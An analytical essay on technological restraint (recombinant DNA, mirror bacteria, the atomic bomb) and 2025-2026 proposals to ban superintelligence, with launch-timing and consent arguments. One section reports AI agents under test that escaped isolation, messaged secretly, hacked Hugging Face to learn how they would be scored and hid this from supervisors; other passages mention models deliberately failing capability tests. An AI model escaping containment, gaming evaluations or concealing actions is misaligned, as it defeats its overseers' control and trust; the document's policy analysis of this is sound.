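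About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work should continue, with precautions as strict as the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The riskiest permitted experiments required air locks, showers and bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

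The participants had also realised that they could breed weakened bacteria, which would make the research safer "by many orders of magnitude". Under the later rules, no more than about one in 100 million of some of these bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The pause ended after seven months, largely because scientists could now do most of what they wanted with much less risk.

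The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, turned the recommendations into rules. From 23 June 1976, the rules applied to NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded (NIH, 1976). Congress considered several bills, including one that would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks, but passed none. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts.

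The rules soon loosened, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. By 1978 the original rules seemed unnecessarily strict. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the precautions for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. In 1982 its advisers voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions it funded, after others had proposed a voluntary code.

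Money strained these arrangements more than scientific curiosity did. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking for the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977, a scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, where several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. Yi reports that the scientists kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them.

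Recombinant DNA is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop for a few months when they agree on what would let them start again. *Trust in Science* notes that scientists tried the same approach when heritable gene editing became practical, publishing an appeal and then holding a larger conference. But Berg's group never wanted to give up recombinant DNA technology. Experience also made it look safer, which allowed the rules to loosen. A pause on AI could have the opposite result if researchers used it to study the models and found them more dangerous than they had thought.

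### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but some biologists saw it as an exciting long-term goal.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of natural molecules, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. It might therefore spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. Several of the 38, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody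 create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund attempts, unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. It did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Support for restraint has since grown. Scientists and funders discussed the danger at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The recommendation doesn't bind any government, so restraint depends mainly on scientists' own judgement and on funders.

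Mirror bacteria are the closest of these cases to "never build", and people acted before the technology existed. But this restraint has hardly been tested. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria thought making one would take at least another decade, so nobody could have built one by 2026 even without the warning. They also gave up little, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

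### The atomic bomb

Szilard persuaded some physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. But by 1939 he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. The American government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project, a secret programme to build a bomb first. Many of its scientists justified working on it by pointing to the danger of a German bomb.

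That danger disappeared before the bomb was ready. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build one, but almost nobody followed him. Soon after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists met and suggested that the work should perhaps stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for continuing so that the United Nations, which was about to be formed, would know about atomic weapons. Joy finds this reason strange and thinks the project continued mostly because of momentum, with the first test only weeks away. The war with Japan was another reason to go on. The scientists kept working after the rival they had set out to beat dropped out, and American AI companies that now cite China might do the same if China stopped.

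In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that burned up the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer told his superior and ordered more calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. Joy gives the revised risk as three in a million and adds that Teller later dismissed the risk entirely. The bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

An estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the calculation about the atmosphere had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that serious, and ignition would have been 1% likely given such an error, the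 total risk would have been about 13 in a million. That is more than four times the figure Joy gives, and most of it would have come from the possible error.

AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists were. The estimate of over 10% from Anthropic's Hubinger is more than 30,000 times three in a million, and no one can settle the matter with a calculation from known physics. Bostrom thinks that if the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% risk that would take ten more years of study to resolve, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of Hitler.

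After World War II the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union did not accept the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but the Soviet Union would probably have succeeded without them a year or two later. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Countries restrained the spread and use of nuclear weapons only after the bomb had been built. No country has used one in war since 1945.

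### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | Atomic bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Many laboratories, one main American funder | A handful of laboratories | A few governments | Several companies, mostly in two countries |
| Expected profit | Large, but few people saw it in 1974 | Small | Military power instead of sales | Enormous, with military power as well |
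| Ease of detection | Hard, except through funders | Hard | Fairly easy, because of large plants and tests | Data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check |
| Substitute | Safer experiments with weakened bacteria | Mirror molecules made by chemists | None that leaders trusted | Narrow AI, for some of the benefits |
| Was restraint temporary? | Yes, seven months, followed by rules | Open-ended, unless evidence shows they are safe | None before the bomb was built | Only brief, partial pauses so far |

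Three cases can't show which of these five factors matters most, because several of them change together. The cases are also famous ones, not a fair sample. People may have quietly dropped many dangerous ideas without historians writing about them, which would make restraint look rarer than it is. Secret programmes can make it look more common, since a country can appear to have given up a weapon that it is still developing. And if a dangerous invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so our survival so far is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

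Having few decision-makers is not enough for restraint, because far fewer people decided to build the bomb than agreed to pause recombinant DNA research. Being easy to detect is not enough either. The expected reward fits the outcomes better. People held back most readily from mirror bacteria, which offered little, and went straight ahead with the bomb, which offered victory in a war. By this measure, AI is the hardest case for restraint, because it promises both money and power.

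AI development looks easier to detect, since training the largest models requires huge data centres full of specialised chips. But Joy argued that a ban is hard to verify when forbidden work looks like permitted work. The same chips can train a model that designs drugs or one that designs its own successor, so inspectors would have to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was. If better methods reduced the computing power needed, even finding the work would become difficult.

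A substitute made the recombinant DNA pause short and tolerable. Narrow AI could similarly ease a pause on superintelligence by providing some of the medicine that people want from it. But narrow AI would be a poor substitute in the eyes of a government that wants to dominate its rivals, or a company whose investors expect it to automate most work.

The only completed pause among these cases lasted seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. It gives some support to Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days between models, but very little evidence about whether governments could sustain a halt for the several decades that Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for enhanced researchers would need.

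## Proposals to ban superintelligence and keep other AI

Some opponents of superintelligence want governments to forbid it while people keep using weaker AI in medicine, science and ordinary work. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 made a similar division, giving up only the riskiest experiments. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ on which AI to forbid, and all of them risk forbidding some useful AI.

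### The four proposals

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include people as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump (Nolan, 2025). They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) later copied these two conditions into a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

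The letter leaves open who would decide that scientists agree, and a few prominent dissenters might prevent a consensus for decades. This vagueness lets both people who hope for superintelligence in 2040 and people who expect that nobody will ever satisfy the letter's conditions sign it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty goes furthest. As Bostrom describes their position, governments would indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the core reason for the ban in four steps.

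1. AI progress won't stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

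Step 3 is the most disputed. Developers can reward an AI for behaving well, but good behaviour doesn't reveal its motives. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares such a system to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them when it suits him. Critics can reply that training usually produces roughly the motives developers intend, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to settle the matter. MIRI's conclusion also depends on current methods, so by itself it supports a temporary ban rather than a permanent one.

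*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, proposes banning AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It would allow "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. Examples include a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions, which is general but doesn't act by itself.

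Aguirre thinks even a perfectly obedient AGI would be dangerous. Rival countries would see it as a threat to their existence and might attack before its owner could use it. Competition would also push executives and generals to leave more and more decisions to machines that work much faster than they do, until all they did was approve the machines' choices. Solving alignment would therefore remove only some of his reasons for a ban.

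Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, is the only one of the four proposals that is a bill before a legislature. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

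| Proposal | What it forbids | How to recognise it | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | AI that outperforms all of humanity at most cognitive tasks | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, large unmonitored groups of chips, research on better algorithms | Mainly by counting chips | No end date |
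| *Keep the Future Human* | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | The combination of traits, with computing power as a rough guide | No set date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, plus a pause on other advanced AI | Capabilities for the ban, training operations for the pause | Never for the ban; when the department is ready for the pause |

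The American pause ends when officials have finished their work, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, and a Congress that liked it could extend it for years by withholding money for staff.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it.

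### The break-in that the sponsors cite

Sanders and Casar cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for their bill. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many AI agents, which it believed it had isolated. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of them got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

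Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked the company to find answers for an assignment. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Either way, nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

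The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its models before releasing them. Rules that apply only to products on sale would not have prevented it, so Sanders and Casar have good reason to cover development too. But the incident is weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the agents were not superintelligent, OpenAI eventually noticed, and better isolation might have stopped them.

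The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind, and accuse all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour those promises. The accusation is too strong for OpenAI, which paused parts of its development after the break-in. But OpenAI itself decided how long the pause lasted, and the bill would no longer let companies make that decision.

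### Where superintelligence begins

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That definition also covers AGI, which OpenAI's president believed the company had reached with GPT-6 Astra, released the same day. If he was right, a permanent ban on superintelligence would have covered a product that people could already use. The definition also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, which might cover a chatbot that becomes an agent once a programmer connects it to other software.

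The sponsors raised the threshold for superintelligence in the bill itself. According to Stan, a system now has to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Whether a system meets that standard depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose an AI does better than the average adult at 95 of 100 kinds of intellectual work, better than the best specialist at 40, and better than all of humanity working together at none. It is a superintelligence compared with the average adult, but not compared with the best specialists or all of humanity. Nolan's account of the Statement uses the comparison with all of humanity, so the same system could be illegal under the Act and permitted under the Statement.

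A system also counts as superintelligent under the Act if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly. A model that couldn't do this alone might be able to as a group of a million copies.

The bill also covers systems with precursors to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that a system with even one of six listed traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. These traits include being able to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to get around restrictions in order to hack computers. In their press release, the sponsors say that today's models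 can hack in this way and can automate research into smarter AI, so by their description the bill would ban leading models now on sale.

Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Governments already do this with dangerous germs and nuclear materials, because waiting for the harm would be absurd. The magazine's objection that the bill is vague is stronger. Deliberate or reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a violation could depend on whether a trait "could lead to" something nobody has built. A company could not know in advance whether a court would find that its new coding assistant "greatly" speeds up AI research.

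Aguirre's definition has a similar difficulty, because autonomy depends partly on how people use a model. A short program can turn a tool into an agent by feeding it one task after another. Even if a company leaves that program out, anyone with a copy of the model can write one. Astra is already general, very capable at many tasks and able to operate other software, so a strict reading of Aguirre's line might exclude it as well.

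Lawmakers could write a clearer test, such as a list of exams that a model must not pass. But developers only find out what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then they may have built what the law forbids. A model might also fail the exams on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid both problems by restricting chips and research, which inspectors can check before training starts. However, these limits would also restrict harmless projects that need a lot of computing power.

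### Enforcement through chips and data centres

Controls on chips are feasible because few companies can make the best ones. Miotti points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that the American company Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. AI data centres are also hard to hide, since the largest use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

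Satellites can't show what a finished data centre is doing, so inspectors would need access to its records and perhaps its chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would have international monitors watch any group of more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Aguirre would cap both the number of operations used to train a model, initially at 10^27, and the speed at which a system may run. The speed limit matters because people can make a finished model more capable by letting it think for longer or by running many copies together.

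Aguirre's threshold is a hundred times higher than the Act's, which is 10^25 operations. In training, one of the best chips of 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A single chip would take about 800 years to reach the Act's threshold, but 8,000 chips could reach it in five weeks. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice as many operations as the Act's threshold.

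The limits become weaker as training needs less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. The table is based on the assumption that training a superintelligence would take 10^27 operations today. The last column shows when eight of the 2024 chips could do it in a year.

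| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Below the Act's threshold after | Within reach of eight chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 4 years | 8 years |
| Half | 7 years | 13 years |
| One-fifth | 21 years | 41 years |

The starting figure is a guess. If superintelligence needed a hundred times as many operations, each date in the table would be 4, 7 or 21 years later. Better chips would make the dates earlier. Still, the calculation shows why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict algorithm research as well as chips. Their plan for enhanced researchers needs a halt of about 40 years, and limits on chips alone would prevent superintelligence for that long only if progress in algorithms slowed to a fraction of its recent pace.

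Restricting research is much harder than counting chips, because a few people can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard. Governments could discourage publication and stop companies from hiring thousands of engineers to look for better algorithms, but they could not stop a mathematician from thinking about the problem at home. Lowering the compute thresholds over time would also help for a while, but the limits would eventually reach university laboratories and then home computers.

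Miotti accepts that the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor within a few years, and takes this as a reason to act soon. He is right that controls are easier to introduce now. But if they will stop working in a decade, a ban only postpones the danger unless it comes with a plan for that decade, such as an intense effort on alignment.

Countries that refuse to join are a further problem. Miotti would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against them. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and, as a last resort, destroy a data centre that a country refused to close. This threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the catastrophe that the treaty's supporters want to avoid, so the United States and China would both have to join willingly. Casar acknowledges that critics, some of them in the technology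 industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the new department to seek an agreement, but American companies would have to stop first.

### Whether a ban is premature

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long argued that fears about controlling superintelligence are premature. In 2024 he wrote that people would need the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He compared the worry to asking in 1925 how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

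AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the comparison with a cat no longer works for intellectual tasks. LeCun could still be right that today's methods will never lead to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would then sacrifice almost nothing, because nobody could build what it prohibited. Biologists similarly lost little by giving up mirror bacteria.

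The objection is stronger against limits on chips and research, because these would hold back ordinary AI from the start. If superintelligence is 40 years away, a treaty that took effect in 2027 would do so for decades and might lose public support long before it was needed. The aviation comparison assumes that people can learn from crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could do so with superintelligence.

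### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would apply even if no pause happened. If campaigners predict a disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. A campaign could also convince governments that AI is worth racing for, drive some activists to violence, or provoke companies into joining forces against safety researchers.

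A pause could also be too weak or exempt too much. Officials might write rules that slow useful products without addressing the real dangers. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. Even under an international agreement, some countries might cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

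Other items on the list are risks of a pause that succeeds in stopping development. The economy might fall into recession, and people might come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Dangers that better AI could have reduced would last longer. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using the system afterward. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it mattered. A short pause could also become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

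Bostrom's most technical worry is an "overhang". If governments stop large training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first developers to resume could make a sudden leap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a five-year pause the same chips would do the work of 243 times as many. People would then face a much more powerful AI without having learned from the models in between.

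It is hard to prevent an overhang without excessive surveillance. The American bill would pause large training runs but let much other progress continue, so it risks a leap when the pause ends. Yudkowsky and Soares would also hold back chips and algorithms, which makes a leap less likely but would require the most intrusive monitoring of the four proposals. A short pause reduces both problems, because an overhang has little time to build up and governments can enforce the pause without a permanent inspectorate.

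Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and no single pause could suffer from all of them, so his list is most useful for designing a pause. A government could reduce several of the risks by setting an end date that only a new vote could extend, refusing any military exemption, and agreeing on inspections with its main rivals before the pause begins. Bostrom also mentions that calls for a pause might bring more money for safety research as a compromise.

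### Whether narrow AI would be enough

On the existing-people view, the greatest loss from a ban would be the medicine that superintelligence might have provided. Supporters answer that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, said there is "simply no need" to pursue it to get the most from AI. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI.

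Some evidence supports these proposals. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Such systems also need much less computing power than leading general models. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. But training it on eight chips, the most Yudkowsky and Soares would allow outside a monitored data centre, would take about ten years, so its developers would have to work in a monitored one.

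New treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly. The same delays could hold back a superintelligence in its first years. If narrow AI already produced more promising drugs than hospitals could test, a superintelligence would add little by inventing still more. But most drugs that enter trials fail, and a much better understanding of the body might let researchers pick the ones that work. It is unclear whether narrow AI could provide that understanding.

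Even a partial success against aging would make waiting easier. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years and without AGI, a treatment will slow age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years to launch superintelligence with about the same risk of dying first as they now face in a wait of less than ten years. Expecting the treatment is enough to change the best launch date, even before the treatment arrives, because people who expect to live longer risk less by waiting.

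On Bostrom's figures, narrow AI would have to achieve a great deal to remove the case for superintelligence. If it doubled people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the highest risk at which an immediate launch beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 94%. This is because the 1,400 years expected with superintelligence is still so much longer. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the cut-off would fall from 44% to 28%. So anyone who doesn't discount future years can reject the case for superintelligence only by believing that narrow AI could deliver centuries of extra life, or by giving weight to something besides their own lifespan.

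The most valuable medical AI may also be hard to keep narrow. A system that reads the whole literature, forms hypotheses, plans experiments and learns from the results would do far more for patients than a protein predictor. It could also do much of the same work in AI research, and that ability is the first precursor trait in the American bill. Developers could keep such a system on the permitted side of Aguirre's line by having scientists approve every step. This would slow research, and a hospital or company would get results sooner if it stopped requiring the scientists' approval.

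## How the answer depends on the goal

A medical AI that needs a scientist's approval for every step might please a voter who wants people to stay in charge and frustrate a patient waiting for a cure. Even if the two agree about everything the system can do, they want different things from AI, and more research on AI wouldn't settle that.

### One launch, two answers

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would lower the risk to 10%. On Bostrom's figures, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. If they launch now, they can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. If they wait, about 22% will die of ordinary causes first. People alive today can then expect about 9 years during the wait and 0.779 × 0.9 × 1,400 years after it, or about 990 in total.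 Launching now is therefore better for existing people. Even if the wait removed the risk entirely, they could expect only about 1,099 years.

Someone who counts all future generations should wait, because waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 90%. This conclusion assumes that other dangers have less than about an 11% chance of ending humanity during the ten-year wait.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
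|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 80% | 90% |
| Expected remaining life at Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | 1,120 years | 990 years |
| Expected remaining life at today's death rate (0.8% a year) | 1,120 years | about 1,170 years |

The answer changes in the last row because Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. At today's death rate, waiting is better for existing people too. The two goals would still conflict if safety work went more slowly. At today's death rate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile for existing people only if it brings the risk below about 14%, while anyone who counts future generations would wait for a much smaller reduction in risk.

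### Ten million years for one percentage point

The case for the second answer is much older than Bostrom's model of when to launch. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

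Bostrom concludes from these numbers that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-million-year delay would waste only about 1% of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in 100 million.

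Bostrom recognized in 2003 that existing people have different interests. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling the galaxy, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some of them could, they would have a strong reason to want it to happen quickly, since they have to stay alive until the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper develops this part of the argument in detail and doesn't contradict the rest.

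The ten-million-year figure doesn't mean that people should wait that long, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk of the launch. As Bostrom summarises the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving equals the yearly risk from everything else. If the 20% launch risk in the example keeps halving every ten years, and superintelligence would end the other dangers, the best wait depends on how large those dangers are. It is about 38 years if they have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and less than seven if they have a 1% chance. On these assumptions, the impersonal view supports delaying the launch rather than never launching.

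Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might then lead a selfish developer to launch sooner, so Binder warns that spreading these techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

### What AI successors would be worth

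Some critics of delay say that the argument from future generations assumes that AI successors would have no value. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy. If the AIs that settled it were conscious and lived well, most of the value at stake could survive human extinction. Ignoring their lives would mean favouring humans merely because they are human. Bostrom's larger estimate makes this objection harder to dismiss, because the simulated people it counts would also be minds in computers.

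Let *v* be the value of a future run by such AIs, as a fraction of the value of a human future. In the example, launching now is worth 0.8 + 0.2*v* and waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.1*v*, so waiting is better by 0.1 × (1 − *v*). This gain is ten percentage points if *v* is 0, as before, and shrinks to nothing as *v* rises to 1. But *v* has to be extremely close to 1 to change the answer. Even if *v* is 0.99, waiting gains a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth a delay of a million years on Bostrom's figures.

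Instead of claiming that *v* is exactly 1, the critics can say that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so there is no reason to assume that it would be worse. However, these AIs would have killed eight billion people to get what they wanted, which is some evidence that they would care little about anyone's well-being. They might also not be conscious, in which case their future would probably be worth nothing. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, *v* has to average more than 1.11 in the other cases to make up for it.

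People can also simply want humanity to continue, as many want their family or culture to continue. This goal is coherent, but someone who holds it can't also claim to count every mind equally.

### Consent

None of these calculations accounts for whether people have agreed to the gamble. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI was then about to launch, but notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

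The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% a release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and several companies release new models every year.

A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this requirement doesn't extend easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, but without a veto some people face the risk against their will. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he specified a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has held such a vote, so for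 now the goal of consent supports "not yet" rather than "never", because a well-informed majority could choose to launch even at a 20% risk, though future generations would have no say.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people expose one another to a risk of death all the time. Drivers may run someone over, and anyone who talks to a neighbour may pass on the flu. He concludes that it can't always be wrong to risk other people's lives, so the argument has to be about the size of the risk. This is a good reply to a demand for everyone's individual consent, but it is weaker against Häggström's democratic version of that demand, since voters choose the governments that set speed limits and license drivers.

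A more serious difficulty is that people who haven't agreed to wait will also die because of the delay. Someone who dies of cancer in the ninth year of a pause might well have voted to launch. To treat waiting as the default, Häggström needs a reason why killing people with a new technology is worse than letting them die without it. Many people believe it is, but that is a further moral claim, and appealing to consent alone doesn't establish it.

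### What the public wants

Häggström's standard is global, but the polls here cover only Americans. Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In February 2026, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Half of voters said the same in a September poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although people worried more about humans using AI to harm others.

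It is less clear whether Americans want a ban. In September 2026, the news site Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But that same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll that found Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

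Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety standards. The ban would have ended once research proved such systems safe, so neither figure measures support for a permanent ban.

Pollsters sometimes group people who say "never" with people who say "not yet". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, reports that 64% of adults said developers should wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. Nolan quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to include everyone except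 the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and therefore people who were undecided.

In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick should want the earliest launch of superintelligence. But the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom allows that groups may differ in how risky they think AI is, and that old people may prefer a later launch because they also care about their grandchildren. The survey also didn't ask when people would launch a superintelligence, but its results are a reason to ask older people before hurrying for their sake.

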